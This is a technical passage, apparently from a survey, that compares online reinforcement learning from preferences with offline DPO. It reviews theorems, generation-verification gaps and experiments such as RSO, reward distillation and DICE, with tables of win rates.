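Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the effect of each token a language model chooses is known in advance. Reinforcement learning can therefore work out the consequences of a reward without more human data.

This argument is consistent with the data-processing inequality. Both routes use the same information about preferences, but the online route adds the assumption that the reward is simple. That assumption rules out many policies that fit the comparisons by accident if it is right, but it can rule out the best policy if it is wrong.

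Step 2 is necessary because, if reward models and policies can express the same functions, as in the equivalence theorems, the number of possible functions can't explain why one would need less data than the other. Swamy and colleagues instead rely on research into why very large networks generalize. For example, gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights, and networks tend to learn smooth patterns before irregular ones.

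They don't commit to one of these reasons, but the choice matters. Another reason they list is that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of learning that favours functions with short programs, however long the programs take to run. By this measure, the optimal policy is hardly more complex than the reward, because a short program can describe it as "plan for this reward". The hypothesis needs a measure that also counts the work of planning, as circuit depth does. Circuit depth is a natural measure for a language model because the model passes each token through a fixed number of layers.

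### The restricted-search theorem

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-stage procedure is equivalent to a restricted search over policies. They start with any subset of the possible reward models, called R_sim, and collect the policies that are optimal for those rewards in a second set, Π(R_sim). As in their first equivalence theorem, the objective rewards entropy and leaves out the reference policy. The result is

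```
fit a reward from R_sim to the comparisons, then apply reinforcement learning
    =  choose the policy in Π(R_sim) that best predicts the comparisons
```

Both sides assume exact optimization. In the original version of the paper, the theorem also requires that the policy network can represent the optimal policy for the learned reward, and that the reward defined by the best restricted policy belongs to R_sim. Swamy and colleagues later restated these requirements as one condition, that the network can represent the optimal policy for every reward in R_sim. This is weaker than requiring the policy and reward classes to match, because the network doesn't have to represent the optimal policies for complicated rewards.

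The proof uses the same cancellation as DPO. Each policy in Π(R_sim) predicts the comparisons exactly as well as the reward it came from, so the best reward leads to the best policy in the restricted set.

In the door example, suppose R_sim contains only three rewards, each scoring one colour 1 and the other two 0. The comparisons favour blue, so fitting the reward model selects the reward for blue, and reinforcement learning turns it into a policy that writes blue 58% of the time and red and green 21% each. Comparing the three policies directly with the data selects the same policy. It scores 0.657 on the true objective, better than the reference policy's 0.597 but worse than the 0.693 that unrestricted DPO reaches with unlimited data. With only a handful of comparisons, the restricted search could easily do better than unrestricted DPO, because a few odd verdicts can't change its policy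 much.

The theorem holds for every subset of rewards, including one that contains only complicated rewards. It therefore shows what reinforcement learning does when the rewards are restricted, but not that training a reward model restricts them or that the restriction improves the policy. Those claims rest on the first two steps of the argument. Swamy and colleagues add that they see no other practical way to impose the restriction, since a developer has no easy way to limit DPO to policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

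### Proper and improper learning

The hypothesis can also be described in terms of learning theory. When the truth is known to belong to a certain set of functions, a proper learner must choose its answer from that set, while an improper learner may also choose from outside it. If the best policy is optimal for some simple reward, two-stage training is proper and DPO is improper, because DPO searches a larger set that includes many policies that are not optimal for any simple reward.

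Theorists have proved that improper learning sometimes saves computation, because a larger set can be easier to search. However, a learner may need more data to narrow down the larger set. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the saving isn't worth the extra data in preference training, where human comparisons are scarce. Their claim is about the amount of data needed, unlike the Sudoku account of imputed labels, in which redundant labels reduce the computation needed.

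### Why a one-to-one map doesn't make both sides equally easy

Apart from a constant for each prompt, every reward corresponds to one optimal policy and every policy to one reward. One may still be harder to learn than the other, because a one-to-one map can be easy to compute in one direction and hard in the other. For example, every pair of prime numbers has a different product, and multiplying two large primes is quick, but no known method for ordinary computers recovers them quickly from the product.

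The reward that corresponds to a policy is the sum of the log probabilities the policy gives to each token in a response. Getting from a reward to its policy requires the value function that Shi and colleagues describe, which depends on all the ways the response could continue. A policy's internal scores for the next token encode this function. DPO adjusts these scores, so it has to learn the value function from the comparisons, even though its loss resembles a reward model's. Swamy and colleagues conclude that expressing the policy as a reward doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning to write.

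When a map is hard to compute, one side may need more data because the network must store the results of the planning calculation and learn them from the comparisons. The difficulty of the computation alone doesn't imply this. Shi and colleagues prove in their sparse-reward theorem that a DPO policy can need more comparisons for this reason in one artificial task.

Some rewards don't create this difficulty. Suppose all responses have the same length and the reward subtracts one point for every swear word. If we ignore the reference policy, the optimal policy makes each swear word less likely by the same factor wherever it might appear. This requires no planning, and the value function is about as simple as the reward. The size of any gap in complexity or data therefore has to be established for each task.

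### Does a small reward model suffice?

Swamy and colleagues use network size as a stand-in for complexity. They trained reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and used each for best-of-N sampling, with N up to 25. The summaries came from SFT policies with 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters. All three reward models picked about equally good summaries from each policy, while the larger policy wrote better summaries than the smaller one. Swamy and colleagues conclude that approximating the reward takes a smaller network than writing well does.

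Other work supports the first half of this conclusion. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, a reward model with five times as many parameters raised the policy's average score by only 0.6 points. But reward models can stop improving with size for other reasons. All of Swamy and colleagues' reward models were trained on the same human comparisons, and noise in those comparisons may limit large and small models alike. GPT-4o's preferences may also differ from the labelers', so a reward model that predicts human choices better won't necessarily pick summaries that GPT-4o prefers. The 2.8-billion-parameter reward model did predict held-out human choices slightly better than the smallest one.

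The evidence about policies is weaker. Larger Pythia models wrote better summaries even before preference training, probably because they had learned more about language. This doesn't show that the optimal policy for a given reward needs a larger network. A more direct test would be to train policies of several sizes to imitate the summaries that one reward model selects, and measure how large a policy has to be to succeed.

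### Two attempts to remove the online advantage

If Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis is right, online training should lose its advantage when the reward is as complex as the optimal policy. They tried to create this situation in two experiments, one that made the writing easier and one that made the judging harder. In both, they ran offline DPO, then a round of online DPO starting from the resulting policy.

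The table compares these results with two earlier experiments on full-length summaries, all with 1.4-billion-parameter policies. The ROUGE-L row gives scores between 0 and 1, and the other rows give win rates in percent:

| Task | Source of the original labels | Offline DPO | After an online round | After a second offline epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length summaries | people | 49.7 | 59.3 | 52.2 |
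| Full-length summaries, pairs from the SFT policy | GPT-4o | 56.8 | 65.2 | not reported |
| Two-word summaries | GPT-4o | 21.9 | 23.2 | not reported |
| Full-length summaries, pairs from the SFT policy | ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 0.352 | 0.358 |

#### Two-word summaries

If a response is a single token, generating it requires no planning. The policy's best probabilities follow directly from the rewards of the possible tokens, so learning the policy should be about as hard as learning the rewards. Swamy and colleagues approximated this case with summaries of at most two words, limiting the policy to five tokens instead of 53. GPT-4o wrote the pairs of summaries for training, chose the winner of each pair, wrote the reference summaries and judged the final results.

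The online round raised the win rate by 1.3 points for two-word summaries, compared with 9.6 points for full-length summaries with human labels. With 6,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about half a point, so there may be a small real gain. The lower starting point doesn't explain the difference, because the gain is also smaller in log-odds (0.07 compared with 0.39), the scale that the Bradley-Terry model uses.

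The hypothesis and the coverage explanation both predict this drop. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^23 sequences of five tokens, compared with 10^249 of 53 tokens. Most of these sequences make no sense as summaries, but the offline comparisons can cover a much larger share of the sensible ones when summaries are short. A shorter response also gives the policy fewer tokens in which to drift away from the data.

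The sampling method may matter too. Swamy and colleagues drew their 25 samples at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a policy's most likely choices much more likely. A policy that would normally choose one word 70% of the time and another 30% now chooses the first 99.98% of the time. Full-length summaries have 53 chances to differ, but two-word summaries have only five. The best and worst of 25 two-word summaries may therefore often be identical or nearly identical, which leaves little to learn from. Swamy and colleagues also trained the reward model on GPT-4o's summaries, then used it to score those of a much weaker model.

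The result is evidence against a rival explanation from Razin and colleagues, who attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on exact wording. Their proof covers single-token responses, so on their account, shortening the summaries shouldn't remove the reward model's advantage as a judge. The evidence is only modest, because two-word summaries may reuse many of the words in the training data.

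#### A reward based on a hidden text

ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. If the reference is "first date at the beach tomorrow" and a model writes "first date tomorrow", all three of the model's words match, and they make up half of the reference. Combining these two shares gives a score of 0.67.

Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 summaries of each post from the SFT policy, ranked them by ROUGE-L against the summary that people had preferred (the reference), and paired the best with the worst for training. Neither the reward model nor the policy saw the reference. To judge perfectly, a reward model would need to know the reference for every post, and a policy with that knowledge could copy it. Swamy and colleagues therefore expect judging and writing to be about equally complex.

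As predicted, the online round didn't improve the score, which went from 0.354 to 0.352. A second epoch of offline DPO raised the score to 0.358, so offline training had not yet reached its limit.

Coverage can't easily explain this result. The experiment with GPT-4o's labels differed mainly in the reward. Its training pairs also came from the SFT policy and its summaries were also full length, but its online round gained 8.4 points.

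But the reward model may have been inaccurate. A network has no access to the hidden reference for a new post, so it can learn at most what references usually look like, such as their length and which details they mention. The resulting function is simple and predicts ROUGE-L imperfectly. Labels from an inaccurate reward model would help little, regardless of whether writing or judging is more complex. Swamy and colleagues don't report how accurate the reward model was on this task. If it ranked new pairs little better than chance, that would be enough to explain the result.

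A cleaner experiment would include the reference summary in the prompt. The policy could then learn to copy it, and the reward model could learn to compare it with each candidate summary, so both tasks would be easy and the reward model accurate. If online training still gave no advantage while offline DPO had room to improve, inaccurate labels couldn't be the reason.

### What the amount of data should change

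If the online advantage comes from needing less data, it should disappear once there is enough data to determine the policy completely. Swamy and colleagues didn't see this when they varied the size of their dataset: online DPO kept a roughly constant lead of 10 to 12 points. They reply that even their full dataset is probably far too small to determine a good policy, so the advantage would vanish only with many more comparisons. They also suggest that the reward model may learn more complicated rewards as the data grow, each still simpler than its optimal policy.

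Both replies are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis compatible with almost any pattern over the range tested. A simple statistical model gives a more specific prediction. If each method's error is proportional to the complexity of what it learns divided by the number of comparisons, ten times as much data should shrink the difference between their errors by a factor of ten. A constant lead in win rate doesn't seem to fit this prediction, though win rates may not follow errors closely.

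The same problem weakens the claim that the hypothesis explains all the earlier experiments. Adding prompts, changing the labeler and changing the source of the pairs didn't change the task, so they didn't change how complex judging is relative to writing. The hypothesis therefore predicts an online advantage every time, but so does any explanation that depends on something else these changes left alone. In the revised version, Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't falsified the explanation that reward models generalize better. Measuring the complexity of the trained networks would test their hypothesis more directly, and they suggest using interpretability methods to examine the circuits that reward models and policies have learned.

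### A gap in measured performance

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use the term "generation–verification gap" for something that researchers can measure directly. (Song also led the work on coverage and HyPO.) Their gap is the improvement in performance when a model's outputs are filtered or reweighted by a judge, which can be the same model:

```
gap(f, g) = average true score of f's outputs after filtering by judge g
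            − average true score of f's outputs before filtering
```

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and 55% of the answers it rates highly are correct. The gap is 15 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. Here the relative gap is 15 out of 60, or 25%.

Weighting answers by the exponential of their score, instead of discarding those below a threshold, gives the optimal policy for KL-regularized reinforcement learning. The gap therefore measures how much a model could gain from reinforcement learning with a given judge if optimization were exact.

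Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from base versions of Qwen, Llama and Yi models, which had no instruction or preference tuning. In different runs, a model judged the answers by labelling each one correct or incorrect, by writing out its reasoning before giving a score, or by comparing answers in a knockout tournament. The main tests used mathematical problems.

Some small models, including Llama 2 7B, gained nothing with nearly every judging method, although they could solve some of the problems. With suitable methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. The absolute gap didn't show the same trend, partly because a model that is already accurate has less room to improve and makes mistakes that are harder to spot.

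When Song and colleagues used different models to write and to judge in *Mind the Gap*, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger writer narrowed it. Swamy and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger reward models didn't pick better summaries. Size may have mattered more in *Mind the Gap* because its judges had no training on preference data and had to rely on their pretraining. Judging a mathematical solution may also take more ability than judging a summary.

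Results for Qwen-2 models on two other tasks show how far measured performance can depart from complexity. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

| Measure | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, accuracy before filtering | 13.87 | 29.09 | 41.45 |
| Trivia, gap | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Sudoku, accuracy before filtering | 0.62 | 2.09 | 8.82 |
| Sudoku, gap | 0.04 | −0.07 | 16.99 |

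The Sudoku puzzles were four squares wide. For puzzles of arbitrary size, checking a solution is fast, while finding one is believed to require exponential time. Yet only the largest models improved by judging their own answers, with Qwen-2 72B nearly tripling its accuracy. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models lack the reasoning needed even to check a grid. A model can therefore fail to benefit from checking its answers even when the task is, in theory, easier to check than to solve.

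A model can have a positive gap without being better at judging than at writing, because its judgements only need to correlate with the truth. If 40% of its answers are correct and it judges both correct and incorrect answers accurately 60% of the time, half of the answers it accepts will be correct. That is a gap of ten points, even though its judgement is only slightly better than chance.

For the same reason, a positive gap doesn't explain the advantage of online training over DPO. Swamy and colleagues found that an offline DPO policy improved when they used its own implicit reward to select among its samples. Online training benefits from a separate reward model only if that model selects better than the policy's implicit reward does. Their best-of-N results show that it did, but not whether the reason was simpler rewards, less dependence on wording or better training settings.

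Song and colleagues also trained each model on the answers it had accepted, measured the gap again, and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, at similar rates for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to get a question right at least once in a few attempts, but less likely to in many attempts. They had probably discarded some rare correct answers that they failed to recognize. Online preference training with a fixed reward model may have a similar limit, since its repeated rounds also add no new evidence about quality.

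### A direct test of how much data recognition needs

The hypothesis is that a network needs less data to learn to judge than to write. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured this for facts. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and wrote ten differently worded training sentences for each. They then used these sentences to fine-tune two sizes of model from each of four open families. After every epoch, they asked the models to supply the missing name (generation) and to say whether a proposed name was right (verification).

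In experiments by Davidson and colleagues, every model learned to verify before it learned to generate. At some points in training, verification accuracy was well above chance while generation accuracy was still near zero. This gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in one small model, Phi-4 Mini. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation accuracy collapsed while verification accuracy declined more slowly.

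This doesn't necessarily contradict the near-zero gaps for trivia in *Mind the Gap*, because the two papers measure different things. Davidson and colleagues show the model the correct answer and ask whether it is right, while *Mind the Gap* has the model judge only answers it wrote itself. A model that recognizes the correct answer but never writes it has a large gap by the first measure and none by the second, because filtering can't select an answer that isn't among the samples. The gaps in *Mind the Gap* may also be small because the models could answer most of the trivia questions either reliably or not at all.

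The pattern also appears in larger models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a proposed score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, for an average of 84%. Guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right, so 84% is about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect. The model was still better at checking scores than at producing them, but by less than the raw percentages suggest.

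These experiments are the closest available support for step 2 of the hypothesis, because the same network learned both skills from the same sentences and needed less exposure to learn verification. But the models learned from statements of fact rather than comparisons, and the experiments didn't use a reward model. Recognizing a name is also much less demanding than judging a summary.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap between checking and writing: factual, computational (as in Sudoku), and aesthetic (as when a reader recognizes great prose but can't write it). Preferences between summaries are at least partly aesthetic. For aesthetic gaps, Davidson and colleagues cite evidence that language models can prefer a stronger model's answers to their own without being able to match them. They also note that aesthetic quality is hard to measure objectively, which makes it difficult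 to compare how much data it takes to learn judging and writing on the tasks where the online advantage is best documented.

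## What happens when samples and labels are varied separately?

Online training changes both the responses a policy learns from and the judge that labels them. Experiments that change mainly one of the two suggest that new responses usually matter more than new labels on old responses. Labeling an ordinary fixed dataset with a reward model adds little, while a policy can improve by training on its own samples even when it labels them itself. But almost all of these experiments also change something else, such as the loss, the reference policy or the strength of the judge.

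### The nine combinations

The responses can come from a fixed dataset, from the starting policy (usually the SFT model) or from the current policy. The labels can come from the true judge, from an explicit reward model trained on the true judge's comparisons, or from the policy's own implicit reward. That makes nine combinations. Offline DPO uses fixed responses with true labels, and standard online training uses current responses with reward-model labels. Every explanation except exploration can account for an advantage of online training, so comparing these two combinations doesn't distinguish between them.

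Three other combinations are more informative. The table gives the gain that each explanation roughly predicts over offline DPO on a dataset of other models' responses:

| Explanation | Fixed responses, reward-model labels | Starting policy's responses, true labels | Current policy's responses, its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor coverage | little or none | clear gain | none, possibly harm |
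| Fresh samples make the optimum easier to reach | little or none | small gain | clear gain |
| Exploration brings new evidence | none | depends on what the new labels add | none |
| Reward models generalize better | small gain | little or none | little or none |
| The policy is misspecified | little or none | depends on the balance of pairs | little or none |
| Checking is easier than writing | small gain | little or none | little or none |

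The coverage account predicts no gain from the policy's own labels because they favour the answers the policy has already drifted towards. Suppose the reference policy in the door example is uniform, and training on comparisons of only red and green has left the policy with probabilities of 0.01 for red, 0.02 for green and 0.97 for blue. Blue is now the only colour that is more likely than under the reference policy, so it has the highest implicit reward, however bad an answer it is. More training on the policy's own labels would make blue even more likely.

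The better generalization and easier checking explanations make the same predictions because both attribute the online advantage to a better judge. They differ only on why the judge is better. Varying samples and labels can't distinguish between them, so Swamy and colleagues changed the task itself in their experiments with two-word summaries and ROUGE-L.

### Reward-model labels on old responses

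Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss throughout their experiments partly because they saw no clear way to use a reward model in offline training. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, propose one. They train a reward model on the comparisons, have it score the same pairs once, and then fit the policy to the differences in score. For the beach post, the loss is

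```
loss = ( [r(a) − r(b)] − [β·log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − β·log(π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x))] )²
```

The first bracket is the reward model's margin between the two summaries, and the second is the policy's implicit margin. If the reward model scores *a* 0.8 above *b* and β is 0.1, the loss is zero when *a*'s log-ratio exceeds *b*'s by 8. With DPO, the loss on a pair that labelers judged only once always falls as this gap widens.

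Fisch and colleagues show that if every response appears in only one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response, the DPO loss can approach its minimum while the policy gives almost no probability to any winning response. Changing β affects how fast training approaches this outcome but doesn't prevent it. They also study a toy policy that ignores word order. Training it on one pair shifts probability from the winning text towards a text that repeats a single word, the one that the winning text uses most often relative to the losing text.

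Distillation provably finds the optimal RLHF policy if the data include every possible pair of responses and the policy can be any distribution. The policy then needs no samples of its own. If the data include only some pairs, the old gaps remain. For example, a reward model's scores for red and green still give no information about blue.

Fisch and colleagues ran their main experiment on the Reddit summaries. They relabelled every pair with an "oracle" reward model trained on the human comparisons, and treated its preferences as the true ones. The oracle scored the longer summary higher in 61% of pairs. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, so that length became a misleading clue. The policy and the reward model started from the same small version of Google's PaLM 2, so a stronger reward model cannot explain any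 gain.

When the longer summary won at most half the time, every version of distillation significantly outperformed both DPO and IPO. When it won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. IPO and distillation both use a squared error, but IPO pulls every pair towards the same gap, while distillation uses a gap that depends on the reward model. The squared error alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although distillation still gave the policy graded scores, while DPO uses only winners and losers.

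On data without an artificial length bias, the improvement nearly disappeared. Fisch and colleagues trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. The distilled policy beat the SFT policy 65.6% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. Head to head, the distilled policy and DPO each won 48.2% of the time, and the rest were ties. A policy distilled from an ensemble of five reward models did slightly better, winning 49.7% against DPO's 46.9%. In the summary experiment, the ensemble's members were trained on subsets deliberately chosen to have different length biases, so the method relied on the developers knowing in advance that length was a likely problem.

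Relabelling old responses therefore helps most when the dataset contains a misleading pattern. On ordinary data, it improves results by much less than the six points Swamy and colleagues gain from full online training, though the tasks and judges differ. If better judging causes the online advantage, most of the benefit must come from judging new responses.

### Samples from the starting policy

Swamy and colleagues come close to changing only the responses in the experiment where GPT-4o labelled pairs of summaries from the SFT policy. They designed it to test whether reward models gain more than policies from a broad mix of responses, which they accept happens in some tasks. In a maze, for example, a reward model can learn by comparing a route that reaches the goal with almost any route that doesn't, while a policy needs comparisons that show the best direction at every square.

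Combined with their main experiment, the narrow dataset fills several cells for the 1.4-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4o judged every win rate:

| Responses used in training | Labels used in training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human dataset, from many models | people | 49.7 |
| SFT policy | reward model trained on human labels | 56.1 |
| SFT policy | GPT-4o | 56.8 |
| SFT policy | reward model trained on GPT-4o labels | 58.8 |
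| Offline DPO policy | reward model trained on human labels | 59.3 |
| Offline DPO policy | reward model trained on GPT-4o labels | 65.2 |

When a reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels replaces GPT-4o as the labeler of the SFT policy's responses, the win rate changes from 56.8% to 58.8%. Swamy and colleagues regard the two results as roughly equal. The two-point difference could be noise, or it could come from the choice of pairs, because the online method trains on the best and worst of 25 summaries.

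Changing the responses appears to matter more than changing the labels. Offline DPO scores 7.1 points higher with the SFT policy's responses and GPT-4o's labels than with the human dataset. This fits the coverage account, but GPT-4o also judges the final summaries, so training on its labels should help by itself. One estimate of that benefit is the 2.7-point difference between the two reward models when both label the SFT policy's responses. Subtracting it leaves about four points for the change in responses. The estimate is rough because the reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels was also trained on the SFT policy's summaries and may judge them better for that reason.

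The runs in the last two rows of the table differ in another way, because they began with the offline DPO policy. They therefore had an extra round of training and a reference policy that offline DPO had already changed. Swamy and colleagues report no second offline epoch for the narrow dataset, but one added only 2.5 points on the human dataset, so more training alone probably doesn't explain the 8.4 points that the online round added on the narrow dataset.

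It is less clear that sampling from the improved policy is better than sampling from the SFT policy. Using the improved policy's samples raises the win rate by 3.2 points with the human comparisons and 6.4 points with the narrow dataset, but lowers it by 1.4 points for the 2.8-billion-parameter policy. Newer samples may matter mainly when the starting policy rarely produces the best responses, as in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments with rewards for length.

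### Samples that resemble the optimal policy

A developer can also approximate the responses of a better policy before training one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) do this with a method called RSO in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. They argue that DPO estimates the optimal policy, so it should learn from pairs of responses generated by that policy, which no dataset contains.

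RSO samples 64 responses to each prompt from the SFT policy and scores them with a reward model. It then accepts each response with probability

```
exp( (reward − highest remaining reward) / β )
```

until it has eight. With β at 0.5, the method always accepts the best response, accepts one that scores half a point lower 37% of the time, and accepts one that scores a full point lower 14% of the time. With enough candidates, the accepted responses follow the distribution of the optimal policy for the learned reward. The reward model then labels pairs of them, and the policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss.

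Liu and colleagues compared three datasets: the original human comparisons, pairs from the SFT policy with reward-model labels, and RSO's pairs. They used Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. The figures are win rates in percent against the responses used for SFT, with a large PaLM 2 model as judge:

| Training pairs | Summaries, 770-million policy | Summaries, 11-billion policy | Dialogue, 770-million policy | Dialogue, 11-billion policy |
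|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 67.7 | 85.0 | 24.0 | 52.8 |
| SFT policy, reward-model labels | 69.0 | 85.7 | 39.6 | 66.8 |
| RSO, reward-model labels | 71.9 | 86.0 | 41.0 | 70.3 |

The reward model has 11 billion parameters, 14 times as many as the smaller policy, so its greater strength could explain that policy's gains. With the larger policy, which is the same size as the reward model, the gain from RSO falls from 4.1 points to 1.0 for summaries but stays at about 17 for dialogue. The reward model still has one advantage over both policies, because it takes the two responses as input together.

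Most of the improvement in dialogue comes from replacing the human dataset's responses with the SFT policy's. The gain is much larger than for summaries, and a plausible reason is that the dialogue dataset differs more from what the policy writes. Better labels are an unlikely reason, since the reward model is slightly less accurate on held-out dialogue comparisons (69.8%) than on summary comparisons (73.2%). New prompts are also unlikely to explain the difference, because the sampled dialogues use prompts from the same dataset as the human comparisons, while the sampled summaries use a separate set.

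For summaries, human raters ranked the policies differently from the automatic judge. Asked to choose the best of three summaries, they picked the policy trained on human comparisons 21% of the time, the one trained on the SFT policy's responses 10%, and the RSO policy 48%. The order was the same with a second loss. For dialogue, the shares were 15%, 22% and 31%, in line with the automatic judge. So for summaries, the human ratings didn't confirm that samples from the SFT policy with imputed labels are better than old responses with human labels. This weakens the case for the gain that Swamy and colleagues found on the same kind of data with GPT-4o as judge.

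#### The reward model also chooses the pairs

RSO improves on ordinary SFT samples, even though all its responses still come from the SFT policy. RSO uses the reward model both to label pairs and to select which responses enter the dataset. The nine combinations do not include this selection step.

Liu and colleagues tested this with the smaller policy on the Reddit summaries. Training on pairs drawn from eight SFT samples gave a win rate of 68.5%, and using 64 samples gave 68.8%. A knockout tournament among the 64, in which winners face other winners, raised the rate to 71.1%, close to RSO's 71.9%. The additional samples therefore helped only when the reward model was used to match good responses against each other.

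Selecting responses too strictly can hurt performance. RSO worked better with β at 0.5 than at 0, where it keeps only the highest-scoring responses and relies entirely on the reward model. Training on comparisons between responses also matters. Training the policy just to imitate the best sample gave win rates of only 53.8% for summaries and 25.0% for dialogue. Methods of this kind are common, but Lambert notes that they have no standard implementation and no accepted explanation of why they work so well.

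Liu and colleagues suggest that RSO succeeds because comparing two responses is easier to learn than writing a good one. Swamy and colleagues later developed this idea in more detail. The RSO results fit both this idea and the coverage account. The experiment never has the true judge label the sampled pairs, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from the responses and how much from the reward model.

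### Judges that know more than the comparisons

Guo and colleagues studied online AI feedback, combining fresh samples with labels from a language model much larger than the policy. They tested online versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC (which uses a different contrastive loss) on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. On average, human evaluators preferred the online version to the offline one about 66% of the time.

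The online methods also did better than RLHF in the human evaluation. RLHF trains on fresh responses too, so fresh samples alone probably don't explain this result. The stronger judge and the change of optimizer may each explain part of it. Guo and colleagues show that developers can control the feedback by changing the annotator's instructions. Those instructions and the annotator's training both add outside information, so the 66% is weak evidence about how fresh samples help when the human data stay the same.

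A cleaner way to measure a judge's contribution is to hold the policy and the source of the samples fixed. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes such a comparison. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 writes plans for alignment research experiments and trains on scores for its own plans. In the weak baseline, another copy of Haiku 4.5 gives the scores. In the upper-limit run, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 gives them after up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. The difference between the two runs measures what a stronger judge adds, and the paper reports how much of this gap its own methods recover with fewer expert judgments. However, both judges are prompted models, not reward models trained on a fixed set of human comparisons.

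### Policies that label their own samples

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests the case in which only one explanation clearly predicts a gain. The method, DICE, starts with a model already trained with offline DPO. The model generates several responses to each prompt and scores them with its own implicit reward. It then trains on the best and worst responses with another round of DPO, and the updated model repeats the process.

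The DICE experiments started with two DPO models trained on UltraFeedback, one based on Llama 3 8B and one, Zephyr, based on Mistral 7B. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 9.35 points for the Llama model and 8.02 for Zephyr. DICE also worked better than prompting the policy to judge its own responses. It used no separate reward model, so a better judge isn't necessary for a large improvement.

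Chen and colleagues found two other components of DICE critical. The first is a length penalty. In the first round, the winners chosen by the plain implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers, and the penalty reduced this difference to −21. The penalty gives the policy the outside information that longer isn't better, which is especially valuable because the benchmark corrects for length. The second component mixes old comparisons into the new data, which gives the policy further training on the original labels.

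The reference policy also changes in each round, which compounds the effect of the reward, as Kim and colleagues show. In the original door example with β at 1, a second exact round of DPO with the policy's own labels moves the probabilities of red, green and blue from (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) to (1/14, 4/14, 9/14). The average reward rises from 0.78 to 0.90, the same as after one offline round with β at 1/2. DICE labels only the best and worst responses, which may move the policy even further. Part of its gain may therefore come from a weaker penalty for moving away from the original reference, which a developer could also get by lowering β.

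Results differ on how much a separate reward model adds in this setting. Chen and colleagues report that DICE is competitive with reward models trained on the same data. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, the policy's own labels raised the AlpacaEval win rate by one point, while labels from an explicit reward model raised it by nearly four. DICE's length penalty and reused comparisons may explain its better result, but the two studies also used different models and evaluation settings.

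### Missing and confounded cells

The studies leave two combinations untested, and most of the others come with a confound:

| Responses | True judge | Explicit reward model | Policy's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | offline DPO, the baseline | Fisch and colleagues: graded scores and a different loss | not tested in these studies |
| Starting policy | Swamy and colleagues: the labeler also judges the result | Swamy and colleagues, Liu and colleagues: the reward model also selects the pairs | not tested in these studies |
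| Current policy | Guo and colleagues: the judge is much larger than the policy | Swamy and colleagues: an extra round and a new reference | Chen and colleagues: length penalty, old comparisons and a new reference |

The untested combination in the first row would be a useful control for DICE. After training on its comparisons, a policy could relabel the same pairs with its implicit reward and train on them for another round, using itself as the new reference. Any improvement would have to come from the extra training and the weaker pull towards the original reference, because neither the responses nor the judge would be new. If DICE gained several points more than this control, with the same length penalty in both, the likely reason would be its fresh samples.

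To measure the effect of the labels, researchers could sample one set of pairs from the current policy and have all three judges label the same pairs. The explicit reward model should start from the same checkpoint as the policy and learn from the same comparisons. The pairs would have to be random, because a judge that also picks the best and worst responses changes the samples as well as the labels. Tang and colleagues' experiment with shuffled data suggests that all three runs should also use the pairs in the same order and replace them as the policy changes. With IPO, the same responses and labels helped far less in random order.

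## Do the explanations hold for mathematics, code and long tasks?

Only some of the explanations hold for mathematics, code and long tasks. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the learned reward model with a true checker, such as a program that compares an answer with an answer key or runs code against a test suite. They can then get a true label for every new response with little effort, so the data-processing objection doesn't apply. If online training does better here, the extra labels could be the whole reason, so the result doesn't by itself support any explanation of the gap on human preferences.

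Most studies in these domains also use a different offline method, comparing reinforcement learning with SFT on correct solutions rather than with DPO. Swamy and colleagues nevertheless cite two such studies as further evidence that it is better to learn a verifier than to learn to write directly: *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) and *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025).

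### Card games and street navigation

Chu and colleagues tested whether a model that learns a task under one rule can then follow another. In their card game, GeneralPoints, the model must combine the numbers on four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt includes this rule. In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows directions through city streets. It trains with compass directions such as "northeast", then has to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

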